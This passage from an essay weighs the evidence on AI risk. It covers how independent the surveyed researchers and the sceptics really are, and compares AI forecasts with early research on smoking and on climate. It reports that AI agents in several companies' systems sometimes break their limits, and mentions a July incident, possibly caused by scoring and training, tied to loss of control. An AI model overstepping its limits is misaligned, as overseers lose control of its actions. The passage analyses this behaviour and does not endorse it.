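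The surveyed researchers' answers may still come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. In an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Those models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement with one another, or with the survey's latest median, adds almost no evidence. Human researchers can think for themselves, but many have read the same few authors on the subject.

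The sceptics are also less independent of one another than they seem. Timnit Gebru's research institute started with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which support many other critics of the technology industry. Abdalla and Abdalla found that many university computer scientists have ties to technology companies.

The evidence about the break-in is nearly as strong after allowing for shared donors, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and California's attorney general don't depend on Coefficient and their interests conflict.

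### Compared with smoking and climate

The evidence that AI agents sometimes break their limits is stronger than the evidence for most claims about AI. It shows that the behaviour happens in several companies' systems and suggests a plausible cause, but it includes nothing like the death rates that the Surgeon General's committee had in 1964.

Climate science in the 1990s is a better comparison for the forecasts, because scientists were predicting something that had mostly not happened yet. In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. That was a wide range, but it came from physical calculations that rival groups could repeat and check against measured temperatures. Individual AI researchers'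 answers to the extinction question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, and no accepted calculation can show who is closer.

What is known about loss of control is more like what was known about lung cancer in the 1920s, when surgeons were seeing real cases but had not settled on a cause. Investigators of the July incident also suspect several causes, including the scoring system, the training and the company's haste. AI companies could study the causes as doctors later did with patients, by using their own logs to count how many agents broke their limits under each kind of training and how many did not.
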